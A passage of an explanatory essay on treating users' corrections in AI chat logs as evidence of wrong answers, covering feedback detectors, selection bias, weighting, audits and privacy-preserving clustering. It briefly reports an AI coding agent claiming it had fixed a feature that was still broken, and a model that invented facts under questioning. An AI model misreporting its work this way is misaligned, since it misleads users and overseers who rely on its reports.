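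Jennifer Lackey disputed the principle in 2013. Imagine three students who are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer to an exam question, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. Lackey argues that whether Chad's answer counts depends on how he copied. If he worked through Beth's answer and found no mistake, or considered whether she was reliable before trusting her, he used his own judgment, and his agreement is some reason to prefer Beth's answer to Anna's. If he copied blindly, his answer doesn't count, but Lackey thinks his irrational method explains why, without any principle about dependence.

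Barnett defends the principle with another example. Millions of people judge the sex of a chick by the way it walks, and one person, Dawn, judges it by the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions say that the chick is male, and Dawn says that it is female. The millions are as rational as Dawn and may never have met, but an onlooker should still consider the two answers equally likely, because once one of the millions has answered, the onlooker can predict what the rest will say.

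Barnett concludes that agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that it was unpredictable. If Beth is right five times in six, we should be 83% confident in her answer. If Chad copies her blindly, the figure stays at 83%, because his agreement was certain in advance. If he works independently and is equally reliable, their agreement raises it to 96%. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad copies Beth's answer but has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake. If he never changes a right answer to a wrong one, their agreement raises the figure to about 91%.

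On this account, Lackey is right that checking matters, and we can work out how much. The account also covers the case where Chad only asks himself whether Beth is reliable. When he then copies her answer, the only new evidence is that he judged her reliable, so anyone who already knows that learns nothing more from the copy.

Now suppose someone posts online that Rask has replaced Oblin, and users bring this correction to the assistant. If they merely repeat the post, the developer could have predicted their messages from the post and its popularity, so 240 of these messages are no stronger evidence than the post itself. Messages from users who first looked for confirmation are stronger evidence. Suppose each of these users would always confirm a true post, but would have a 50% chance of discovering that a false one was false and would then drop the matter. Each user who checked and still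 objects then doubles the odds that the post is true, so ten of them raise the odds about a thousandfold.

That figure depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. First, the ten checks have to be independent. If everybody searched for the name and read the same newspaper article, ten checks are worth little more than one. Second, the developer has to know that only ten people checked. If twenty people checked a false post, about ten would miss the mistake and object while the other ten said nothing, and the developer would receive the same ten messages.

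Few users who have checked their correction mention it, and some claim to have checked when they haven't. A correction that links to its source mostly avoids this problem, because the developer can read the source and judge it directly. It then hardly matters how many other people sent the same link.

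## Finding corrections in conversation logs

The Kestria figures assume that somebody has already read the users' replies and counted the objections. A developer starts with 10,000 raw conversations, and software, usually another language model, has to go through whatever the users typed after the assistant's answer. These invented replies show the range:

| User's reply | Type | What to record |
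|---|---|---|
| "No, it's Teo Rask now." | Objection with a correction | Rask instead of Oblin |
| "That's wrong." | Objection without a correction | An objection, no alternative |
| "Are you sure?" | Request for clarification | A doubt, counted separately |
| "Who is the CURRENT prime minister?" | Rephrased question | A possible sign of an outdated answer |
| "Sorry, I meant the president." | Changed question | Nothing |
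| "Just the name, please, no life story." | Preference | Nothing about the fact |

### Sorting the replies

The four kinds of negative feedback mentioned earlier come from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), which adapted them from earlier work on errors in dialogue. The first four rows of the table show one of each, and a fifth category covers praise and thanks. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. These contained 101 pieces of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 objections with a correction, 13 objections without a correction, and 9 positive remarks.

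So only 31 of the 101 were pushback, and even the 18 corrections probably include some that aren't about facts. The researchers' example of a correction begins "No, I wanted", which is a user telling the assistant that it misunderstood the request.

"Are you sure?" is a request for clarification in this scheme, but Huang counts it as pushback. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted 489,283 replies using a third scheme, in which a user who responds to a checkable claim either accepts it, checks it by asking for evidence or confirmation, or challenges it. "Are you sure?" is a check, while "Are you sure? I thought it was Rask" is a challenge because it offers a competing answer. Pushback rates from studies with such different definitions can't be compared directly. Separating checks from challenges is useful for pooling corrections, since a user who only asks for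 a source hasn't claimed the answer is wrong.

The software usually needs to see the assistant's answer as well as the reply, because "Rask" is ambiguous on its own. But the extra context can also mislead it. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tested whether models could detect this from the user's next message. GPT-5.1 scored 26% on a measure where guessing scores 18%. Its score fell to 20% when it also saw the assistant's answer. In one case, a user moved on to a different piece of code, and the model mistook the change of subject for dissatisfaction. Corrections should be easier to find than dissatisfaction, which users often don't express, but a change of subject could cause false alarms in either task.

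### Identifying the disputed claim

Suppose the assistant wrote that Marta Oblin, leader of the Civic Party, has been prime minister since 2021. A user who replies "that's wrong" might mean the name, the party or the year. If nothing else in the conversation settles it, the developer should record an objection to the whole answer rather than guess which part the user meant. The user may also be objecting to an earlier answer. Liu and colleagues treat feedback as referring to the assistant's latest reply, but acknowledge that this isn't always the case.

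The claim may also appear in a conversation that didn't start with a factual question. *WildClaims* (2025) gives examples from WildChat in which requests for profile editing, legal writing and fiction led to answers containing checkable facts, including one about practices in feudal Japan. Someone who asks for help with a letter to Kestria's government might get a draft beginning "Dear Prime Minister Oblin" and reply that the prime minister is now Rask. A developer who searched only for questions about prime ministers would miss this correction.

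Some messages that look like corrections change the question instead. If a user asks who governed Kestria in 2023, gets the right answer, and replies "but Rask runs the country now", the assistant made no mistake. Models are poor at noticing when users contradict their own earlier requests without saying so. In tests reported in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), they tended to classify such messages as normal conversation.

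### Putting corrections in a standard form

Once the software has found the disputed claim, it can rewrite each correction as a short record:

- **Question:** Who is the prime minister of Kestria?
- **Date of the conversation:** 14 May
- **Assistant's claim:** Marta Oblin
- **User's alternative:** Teo Rask
- **Source given by the user:** none

The date of a correction matters because a correction that is wrong in April may be right in May. Names need a consistent format, or "Rask", "T. Rask" and "Teo Rask" will look like three alternatives with modest support instead of one with a lot.

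Tidying the corrections too much can also distort the evidence. If the software turns "Rask runs the country" into "Rask is prime minister", it hides the confusion between president and prime minister that might explain the whole pattern. It should also leave the alternative blank when the user didn't give one. A model with information about Kestria's election could easily fill in Rask's name when the user said only "that's wrong", which would make users appear to agree on Rask when they hadn't.

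### Leaving out personal preferences

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. The objection is reasonable but doesn't make the recipe wrong for anyone else. The study used Gemini 3 Flash to classify negative feedback from real conversations by whether acting on it would improve the answer for another user with the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as meeting this criterion. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's classifications, found 86% correct and 7% incorrect, and didn't know enough to judge the rest.

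More than half of the negative feedback was therefore irrelevant to what other users should be told. The remaining 47.9% includes factual corrections, but also complaints about missing information, faulty logic and safety, which the filter accepts too.

A developer looking for factual corrections would need to change the filter's instructions, which define relevant feedback as feedback that *identifies* an error. That wording invites the model to decide whether the user is right. A model trained before Kestria's election might then discard "it's Rask now" as a mistake, and the developer would lose the corrections that could reveal an outdated fact. It would be safer to ask the model only whether the user is disputing a fact, and to determine who is right later.

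### How much the software misses

*Precision* and *recall* measure a detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are of the kind it was built to detect, and recall is the share of all messages of that kind that it flags.

| Study | Model used | Looking for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B | Any feedback | 43% | 58% |
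| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Any feedback | 61% | 36% |
| Huang | GPT-6.1 Sol | Pushback | about 86% | about 45% |
| Biswas and Lin | Qwen3-30B | Challenges | 92% | not measured |

These studies used different definitions and test data, so the table isn't a ranking. Newer models seem to raise fewer false alarms, but Huang's test suggests even a recent one can miss half of the disagreement. Biswas and Lin's 92% comes from one person's review of 200 replies that the software had labelled as challenges. Nobody checked a sample of the other replies for challenges the software had missed.

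Liu and colleagues made their test harder by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. LMSYS users mostly came to compare models, while WildChat users got access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs with researchers, and used it for everyday tasks. The detector's recall was 69% on short excerpts that ended in a message already known to be feedback, but only 36% on complete conversations. In a separate test that distinguished positive from negative feedback, recall for negative feedback was 58% and precision was 30%. These results differ enough that none of the numbers should be taken as exact.

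The misses can also be systematic. In the 2024 study, the human reader found 13 objections without a correction, but the software never used the category for them. A developer relying on the software would have concluded that users never object without offering a correction.

### Does the feedback help?

Finding feedback is only worthwhile if it can improve the model's answers, and on this the two research groups seem to disagree.

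Liu and colleagues took answers that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write two replacements for each, one with the user's objection provided and one without. A reward model, which is software that scores answers, then compared the two. On the LMSYS data, the version written with the objection scored higher only 48% of the time even when the reward model was given the objection, and 19% of the time when it was not.

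Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on replacement answers from each collection of logs, and compared them with versions trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests. The models trained using the feedback scored higher in three out of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exercises, but lower in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. In the worst case, Mistral scored 32 instead of 56. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

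Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the feedback was good and the scoring was at fault. To test this they needed answers with known errors, so they took responses by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, largely in programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error at a time. It used four methods:

- reversing cause and effect
- deleting an essential detail, such as the condition in a database command, so that a command to remove inactive accounts would remove all of them
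- replacing a name, number or software library with a related but wrong one
- reversing a logical condition, such as "only if the user is an administrator"

This gave 2,000 corrupted answers, each with a simulated user's correction. People checked 64 of the answers and agreed that 92% were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers, with and without the correction. They did the same with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The table shows how often they addressed the problem.

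| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Telling a model only that its answer was wrong raised the repair rate by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, compared with 9 and 32 for a full correction. This fits an observation in *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) that language models generally need some hint about an error before they can find it reliably.

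An AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed. Its verdicts agreed well with a human's on the inserted errors (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On real complaints the kappa was only 0.24, so the lower half of the table is much less reliable.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real complaints that Gemini 3 Flash had resolved with feedback but not without it, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two answers was better. The judge should have preferred the repaired answer every time, but it did so in only 34% of cases and preferred the unrepaired answer in 63%. For Qwen's answers, it chose the repaired one 54% of the time. On inserted errors, it chose the repaired answer 55% of the time for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. Style seems to be part of the reason, since models working without feedback made more changes to tone and layout,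 and the judge apparently favored those changes while overlooking the error.

Both groups found that automatic judges often favour answers written without the user's feedback. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that feedback is a noisy guide to better answers, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues thought the judges were bad at recognising when an answer had been fixed. The corrupted answers are good evidence for the second explanation, because the right answer was known in those cases.

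The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' training results, because it tested whether feedback helps a model fix a particular answer and involved no training. It also removed personal preferences first, which Liu and colleagues didn't do. An AI judge scored both of Liu's benchmarks, so biased judging may explain some of the poor WildBench results, but nobody has rescored them to check. A developer can reasonably expect a correction to help repair the disputed answer, but it is still doubtful whether training on thousands of unfiltered corrections improves a model.

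### Corrections that may be false

Neither study measured how often users' corrections are true. The simulated corrections to corrupted answers were right by design, because the model that inserted the error also wrote the correction. With real complaints, an answer counted as repaired if it did what the user asked, so if Oblin is still prime minister and a user insists on Rask, a new answer naming Rask would count as a success.

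Biswas and Lin likewise note that their transcripts don't establish whether a challenge is correct. Huang comes closer by comparing pushback against right and wrong answers, but relies on AI judges to decide which answers were right. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes two very different objections from a small fact-check, both of which a detector should flag. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned a model until it made something up. Another dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

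### When a failed program settles the matter

Programming offers a better way to check whether users are right, because some of their complaints describe a failure that another person can try to reproduce. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents such as Claude Code. It divided users' pushback into corrections, rejections ("undo that") and *failure reports*, such as "I get a 404 now" or "the tests are failing". In one session, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken.

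Such evidence is limited because the fault may lie in the user's own computer, and a program that runs without errors can still do the wrong thing. The dataset also leaves out some of the worst failures, because sessions aren't saved if the user abandons the agent's work entirely.

The other two categories are less informative about errors. "Correction" in SWE-chat includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", and a user can reject code that works. The dataset's pushback rate, about 46% of prompts, is therefore a poor measure of how often the agents were wrong. Labelling errors make it less reliable still. The model that applied the labels agreed with human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on which kind, while two people labelling independently had agreed 94% and 89% of the time. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better than the chosen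 model but cost too much, since classifying each message meant reading the entire session up to that point.

### How extraction errors affect the count

Suppose a detector finds 45% of objections and never raises a false alarm. It would find 135 of Kestria's 300 objections, giving a measured pushback rate of 1.35%. That is below the break-even point of 2.2% calculated earlier, so the developer would conclude that Oblin is probably the right answer.

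The developer can avoid this mistake by using the same detector to estimate how often users object to right and wrong answers in general. The assumed rates of 1% and 4% then become 0.45% and 1.8%. Each detected objection still has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the break-even point falls to about 1%, so Kestria is above it again. Missed objections do little harm if the detector misses the same share of them for right and wrong answers.

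False alarms do more damage. If the detector also flags 1% of the exposures that drew no objection, the flag rates become about 1.4% for right answers and 2.8% for wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio of a flagged message drops from 4 to 1.9. In Kestria's case, the detector would flag 97 harmless replies along with the 135 real objections, so its precision would be only 58%. The same detector would be much more precise on test data in which half the messages were objections. A developer therefore can't assume that a precision of 86% or 92% in a published test will hold for its own logs, where objections may be far rarer.

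Errors in the records can be worse than errors in the count, because one model reads all the replies. If it misreads "Rask runs the country" once, it will probably misread it the same way two hundred times. These correlated errors come from the model, not the users, and can make scattered complaints look like agreement on a single name. A detector built on the same model as the assistant may also share its outdated beliefs, and so be most likely to dismiss true corrections. To catch these problems, people need to compare a random sample of the original replies with the records made from them, and the sample has to include replies that the software didn't flag.

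## Which users object and which stay silent

Even a perfect detector can find only the objections that users write. To object, a user who receives a wrong answer has to notice a problem, care about it, expect a reply to help, and bother to type one. People drop out at every step, and how many do depends heavily on the subject.

### Two equally wrong answers

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 people the wrong score for last night's football match, and wrongly tells another 10,000 that two medicines are safe to take together. The percentages below are invented, and each is a share of the people who reached the previous step.

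| Step | Football score | Drug interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the answer | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Notice a problem | 40%, or 4,000 | 1%, or 100 |
| Care about it | 50%, or 2,000 | 90%, or 90 |
| Expect a reply to help | 50%, or 1,000 | 50%, or 45 |
| Bother to write | 40%, or 400 | 40%, or 18 |

The pushback rate is 4% for the wrong football score and 0.18% for the wrong answer about a drug interaction, although the drug error could kill somebody. Football fans often see the score elsewhere, but people usually ask about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer. If the developer applied the earlier break-even point of 2.2% to both answers, it would investigate the score and conclude that the medical advice was almost certainly right.

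### How often users give feedback

Rating buttons produce little data. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2024) report that people talking to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022, clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 5–6% of the time. People at work may click even less. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used an internal coding assistant and found that they rated only 0.6% of turns. An AI model that read the programmers' messages classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive.

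Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, found a similar imbalance in WildChat. They had an AI model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, of which 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Most of the neutral messages they inspected were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

Some of the negative messages objected to correct refusals. Feedback on these refusals is mostly hostile because users who wanted the help have a reason to complain, while users who accept the refusal have little to add. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such cases in a dataset of 186,000 and trained a reward model on the result. On test questions where refusing was right, this model preferred the refusal 90% of the time, compared with only 29% for a model trained on the uncorrected data.

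Other sources contain mostly praise. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 73–76% of the thumbs ratings that Claude received in October and November 2024 were positive. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which summarises a study of ChatGPT use, reports more than four times as many positive follow-ups as negative ones. The ratio was about 7 to 1 in conversations about self-expression but about 2 to 1 for technical help. These products had different users, and the studies defined a positive message differently, so a ratio of praise to complaint is weak evidence of accuracy without a comparable baseline.

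Leaving a conversation is also hard to interpret, because a user may leave when the answer was useless or when it was all they needed. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) treated departure as a sign of a poor reply and made BlenderBot choose replies that users were more likely to respond to. Human raters liked the new replies no better than the old ones, and an AI judge rated more of the new ones controversial.

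People who give up on an assistant also stop complaining to it. In the Google study, programmers who wrote more negative messages in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, but a fall in the pushback rate could be partly due to the unhappiest users leaving.

### Who checks an answer

A user who doesn't already know the answer has to check it to notice a mistake. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of survey participants said they always verify factual content, compared with 52% for numbers and 37% for creative ideas. Users seem to check less often in practice. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates among the systems tested.

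Besides clicking on references, respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) commonly checked answers by searching online or looking at what other internet users had said. When people rely on what other users say, a popular misconception can lead to many corrections that seem independent.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked whether chatbot users consulted other sources, rather than relying on what users reported. They paid 199 participants to answer six difficult factual questions with the help of a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages participants visited. Eighty-two participants consulted non-AI sources on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no significant effect on whether participants did so. People who trusted chatbots more were much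 less likely to consult non-AI sources, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to.

If ordinary users behave like the participants, the same people will supply many of the corrections on every subject, and confident users of AI will supply few. Participants probably checked more than ordinary users do, because they had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

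The evidence on expertise is mixed. Participants who knew more about AI did better when the chatbot was wrong, but those who felt familiar with a question's topic did worse and were more likely to accept the wrong answer. The researchers had picked wrong answers that were common in search results, so half-remembered knowledge may have been especially misleading. A developer shouldn't assume that self-described experts will catch its model's mistakes.

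The chatbot's manner also affected how often participants agreed with its wrong answers. Half of them got a version with emojis and friendly remarks, and they agreed more often than those who got the neutral version. A developer that makes its assistant friendlier might therefore see fewer objections without any improvement in accuracy.

Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 Claude conversations for its AI Fluency Index. Users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often when Claude was producing something such as code or a document. Most of the behaviours measured varied by no more than three percentage points across six widely spoken languages. That is a small difference for a common behaviour but could be a large relative difference for a rare one, and the comparison didn't cover smaller languages. Anthropic also couldn't see checks that people made outside the chat. There is even less evidence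 on age. Yazan and colleagues found that older participants knew slightly less about AI, but left age out of their models of who checks.

### Why few objections don't clear an answer

Users' silence is evidence for an answer only to the extent that they would have been more likely to object if it were wrong. Suppose 500 people receive an answer and nobody objects. For football scores, where 4% of users object to a wrong answer and perhaps 1% to a right one, this lowers a 5% prior probability of error to almost zero. If the rates for drug interactions are 0.18% and 0.1%, the same silence lowers the probability only from 5% to 3.4%. If users can't tell right advice from wrong, the probability stays at 5% however many of them say nothing.

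Most errors may also be in answers that nobody disputes. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers with one reader each, a developer that investigated every complaint would still have missed 96% of the errors.

### Data missing not at random

Online reviews have a similar bias. People who had a wonderful meal or got food poisoning are more likely to review a restaurant than people who had an ordinary dinner, so extreme opinions are over-represented. The average review can therefore differ greatly from the average customer's experience.

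Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything else that is known. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. Suppose people who ask about cooking give more ratings than people who ask about law. If satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic are equally likely to respond, the developer can correct the average by weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. This correction fails if dissatisfied users are more likely to respond.

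It fails because two observed numbers have to determine three unknown ones:

thumbs-up rate = share of good answers × response rate of satisfied users

thumbs-down rate = share of bad answers × response rate of dissatisfied users

Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. Each row of this table fits those figures exactly.

| Share of good answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
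|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 50% |

Collecting more ratings would make the 5% and the 10% more precise, but the developer still couldn't tell which row was true.

### Counting the people who said nothing

A developer that knows how likely users are to voice a disagreement can compensate for the silent ones. *Inverse-propensity weighting* counts each objection as one divided by the probability that the user would have voiced it:

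estimated number of users who disagree = sum of 1 / *p* over all objections

An objection from someone who speaks up half the time counts as two, because a similar user probably also disagreed but said nothing.

Suppose an AI model tells 1,000 users that Oblin is prime minister of Kestria. Of these, 200 are regular users, who voice half of their disagreements, and 800 are occasional users, who voice one in twenty.

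| | Objections | Weight of each | Estimated disagreements | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 regular users | 20 | 2 | 40 | 20% |
| 800 occasional users | 8 | 20 | 160 | 20% |

After weighting, disagreement is equally common among regular and occasional users, even though their raw pushback rates of 10% and 1% suggest that mainly regular users think the answer is wrong. The weighted estimate is that 200 of the 1,000 users disagree, compared with the 28 who objected. This estimate is fragile because three more objections from occasional users, which could easily happen by chance, would raise it by 60.

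The calculation fails if some users never object. For example, 500 more users might listen through a smart speaker and never argue with it. Their probability of objecting is zero, and dividing by zero gives no usable weight. Because they contribute no objections, the formula still estimates that 200 users disagree, as if all 500 agreed with the answer. But any number of them might disagree, so the true share who disagree could be anywhere from 13% to 47% of the 1,500 users.

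Weighting also can't reveal an error that users didn't notice. It estimates how many users believe an answer is wrong, and 9,900 people saw nothing wrong with the drug advice. The 200 people who disagree about Kestria may share a misconception, which weighting would magnify too.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested a version of the method on about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, of which 62.5% counted as good. They simulated users who rated only some of the answers, then tried to estimate that share from the ratings. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting by each topic's response rate gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the estimate was 26% from the raw ratings and 38% from the weighted ones.

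A more elaborate model reached 55% using rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. However, its assumption for satisfied users was centred on 7%, the average rate built into the simulation. A real developer wouldn't know whether its assumptions were that accurate, and the researchers suggest checking the result against a small set of answers whose quality is known.

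### Asking users and paying experts

A developer can measure the missing opinions by asking a random sample of users whether anything in an answer was wrong. If 20% of them say yes and only 2.8% object without being asked, users voice about one disagreement in seven, and the developer can use that measured rate for weighting. Many people will ignore the question, so those who answer are never a completely random sample, but the developer can count how many ignored it. Asking doesn't help with mistakes that users can't recognise.

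To find those mistakes, the developer can pay experts to audit randomly chosen answers. If pharmacists check 500 answers about medicines and find 25 wrong, the error rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. By auditing disputed and undisputed answers separately, the developer can also learn how often objections are justified and how many errors draw no objection. With the total numbers of disputed and undisputed answers, the developer can then calculate how often users object to right answers and to wrong ones, rates that were assumed in the earlier calculations.

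Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) took a similar precaution in *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study of how people use the company's Copilot assistant. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random and another 100,000 from those with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but relied mainly on the random sample because they feared strong selection bias in the rated one. The ratings were still useful, since activities with a larger share of thumbs-up ratings also tended to be those where an AI model more often judged that Copilot had completed the task, with a correlation above 0.75.

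An AI auditor would be cheaper than a pharmacist, but it may overlook the errors that only users can point out. In the experiments with deliberately corrupted answers, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare two attempted repairs, only one of which had fixed the error. It picked the right one 88% of the time for errors it had been able to fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it had needed the user's correction to fix.

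Audits can't replace volunteers either, because they are bad at finding rare mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 concerns the prime minister of Kestria, an audit of 500 random answers has only a 5% chance of including it, whereas 300 users objected to it in a week. Tests built from users' reports, however, miss mistakes that users don't notice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. This is good evidence of progress on mistakes that users notice, but finding out about the rest would require a random audit.

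A developer can also learn more from the objections it already has by comparing each answer with others on similar topics, shown to similar users. When the drug advice was compared with football scores, its 18 objections looked like strong evidence that it was right. But right answers about drugs draw about 10 objections per 10,000 exposures and wrong ones about 18, so the same 18 objections give a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of an error. That raises a 5% prior probability of error to 41%, which is easily enough to justify asking a pharmacist.

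## Finding patterns in complaints without exposing private conversations

To count the objections to an answer, a developer has to collect messages from thousands of conversations, many of them private. Someone who disputes the assistant's advice about two medicines may have just explained what they take and why. Employees could sort the messages by reading them, but that would expose users' private information, and there would be too many messages to read.

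### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio for this kind of problem and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Language models read the conversations, and analysts see only the results. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with these main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
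2. Another model converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It chooses a number of central points and assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private information.
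6. A model audits the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Private information includes facts about small groups, so a summary shouldn't identify a village of 100 people. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, versus 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

A developer could use the same design to group disputed claims by asking different questions, such as whether the user disputes a factual claim, which claim it is, and what the user says instead. Clio clusters answers to open-ended questions and counts answers to yes/no questions. Researchers at Oxford used it in 2026 to study how people feel while talking to Claude. Anthropic (2026) reports that their early results link pushback to conversations in which Claude refused or disagreed. This fits Huang's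 finding that people object more when an assistant contradicts them.

The questions need to allow for conversations in which nobody disputes anything. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small.

### What broad clusters hide

Clio's privacy instructions would remove the most useful part of a correction. One of its prompts, quoted in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), forbids proper nouns. "The prime minister of Kestria is Teo Rask" might then become "the user corrects the name of a head of government" and be grouped with similar corrections about every other country. A developer could let the model keep the names of countries and office-holders, but would have to trust the model to distinguish a minister from a private citizen.

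Even with the names left in, opposite corrections can be grouped in the same cluster. Suppose that, when asked who Kestria's prime minister is, the assistant answers Rask if it searches the web and Oblin if it doesn't. Some users will write "it's Rask, not Oblin" and others "it's Oblin, not Rask". The two messages share the same words and subject, so their embeddings will probably be close. A cluster called "corrections about Kestria's prime minister" would contain both and hide the disagreement. It is safer to use embeddings only to recognise different wordings of the same question, then count the assistant's claims and the users' alternatives from the standard records described earlier.

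The boundaries between clusters are also partly arbitrary. According to Anthropic's guidance, small differences in how Claude describes a conversation can split one topic across several clusters, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The 240 corrections naming Rask could therefore fall into six clusters of 40, each too small to keep if the minimum is 50. Anthropic merges some undersized clusters, so the corrections might still be kept in a broader group. The company recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to see what each category contains.

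Sampling can remove a rare error before clustering. Suppose the assistant has 100 million conversations a week, including the 10,000 about Kestria's prime minister. A sample of about 250,000, the size used in Anthropic's studies with outside researchers, would contain about 25 of the Kestria conversations and probably no more than one correction naming Rask. The developer should instead search all the conversations for pushback and cluster only what it finds. A detector that finds 45% of objections would leave 108 corrections naming Rask, well above a minimum of 50. The wrong drug advice in the earlier example drew only 18 objections, so it would fall below that minimum even with a perfect detector.

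Lowering the minimum makes leaks more likely, but how much more is hard to say. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other identifying strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, they revealed planted strings from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete anything that looked like an identifier. This stopped every measured leak but cut the published clusters from 54 to 32. Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, so deleting identifiers might have been enough to protect these strings, though it wouldn't protect a person whom a summary describes without using an identifier.

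Privacy also makes the tool's mistakes harder to notice. Anthropic withdrew the answers to one of the Oxford researchers' questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters, but nobody could check the underlying conversations. The outside researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users ask for different things.

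### Adding noise to a count

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions, so nobody can calculate how much they protect. Tamkin and colleagues say formal guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that produces detailed text. The best-known formal guarantee, *differential privacy*, limits how much any one person's data, or any one conversation, can change a published result.

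Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method M of producing results is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E:

P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values make it stronger. The number δ (delta) is an extra allowance, which developers keep very small. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including a particular conversation can't make any result more than about 2.7 times as probable as it would otherwise be.

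A developer can meet this standard for a single count by adding a random whole number to it. Suppose it wants to publish how many users named Rask, with ε set to 1. It could draw the random number from this distribution:

| Number added | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| +1 or −1 | 17% each |
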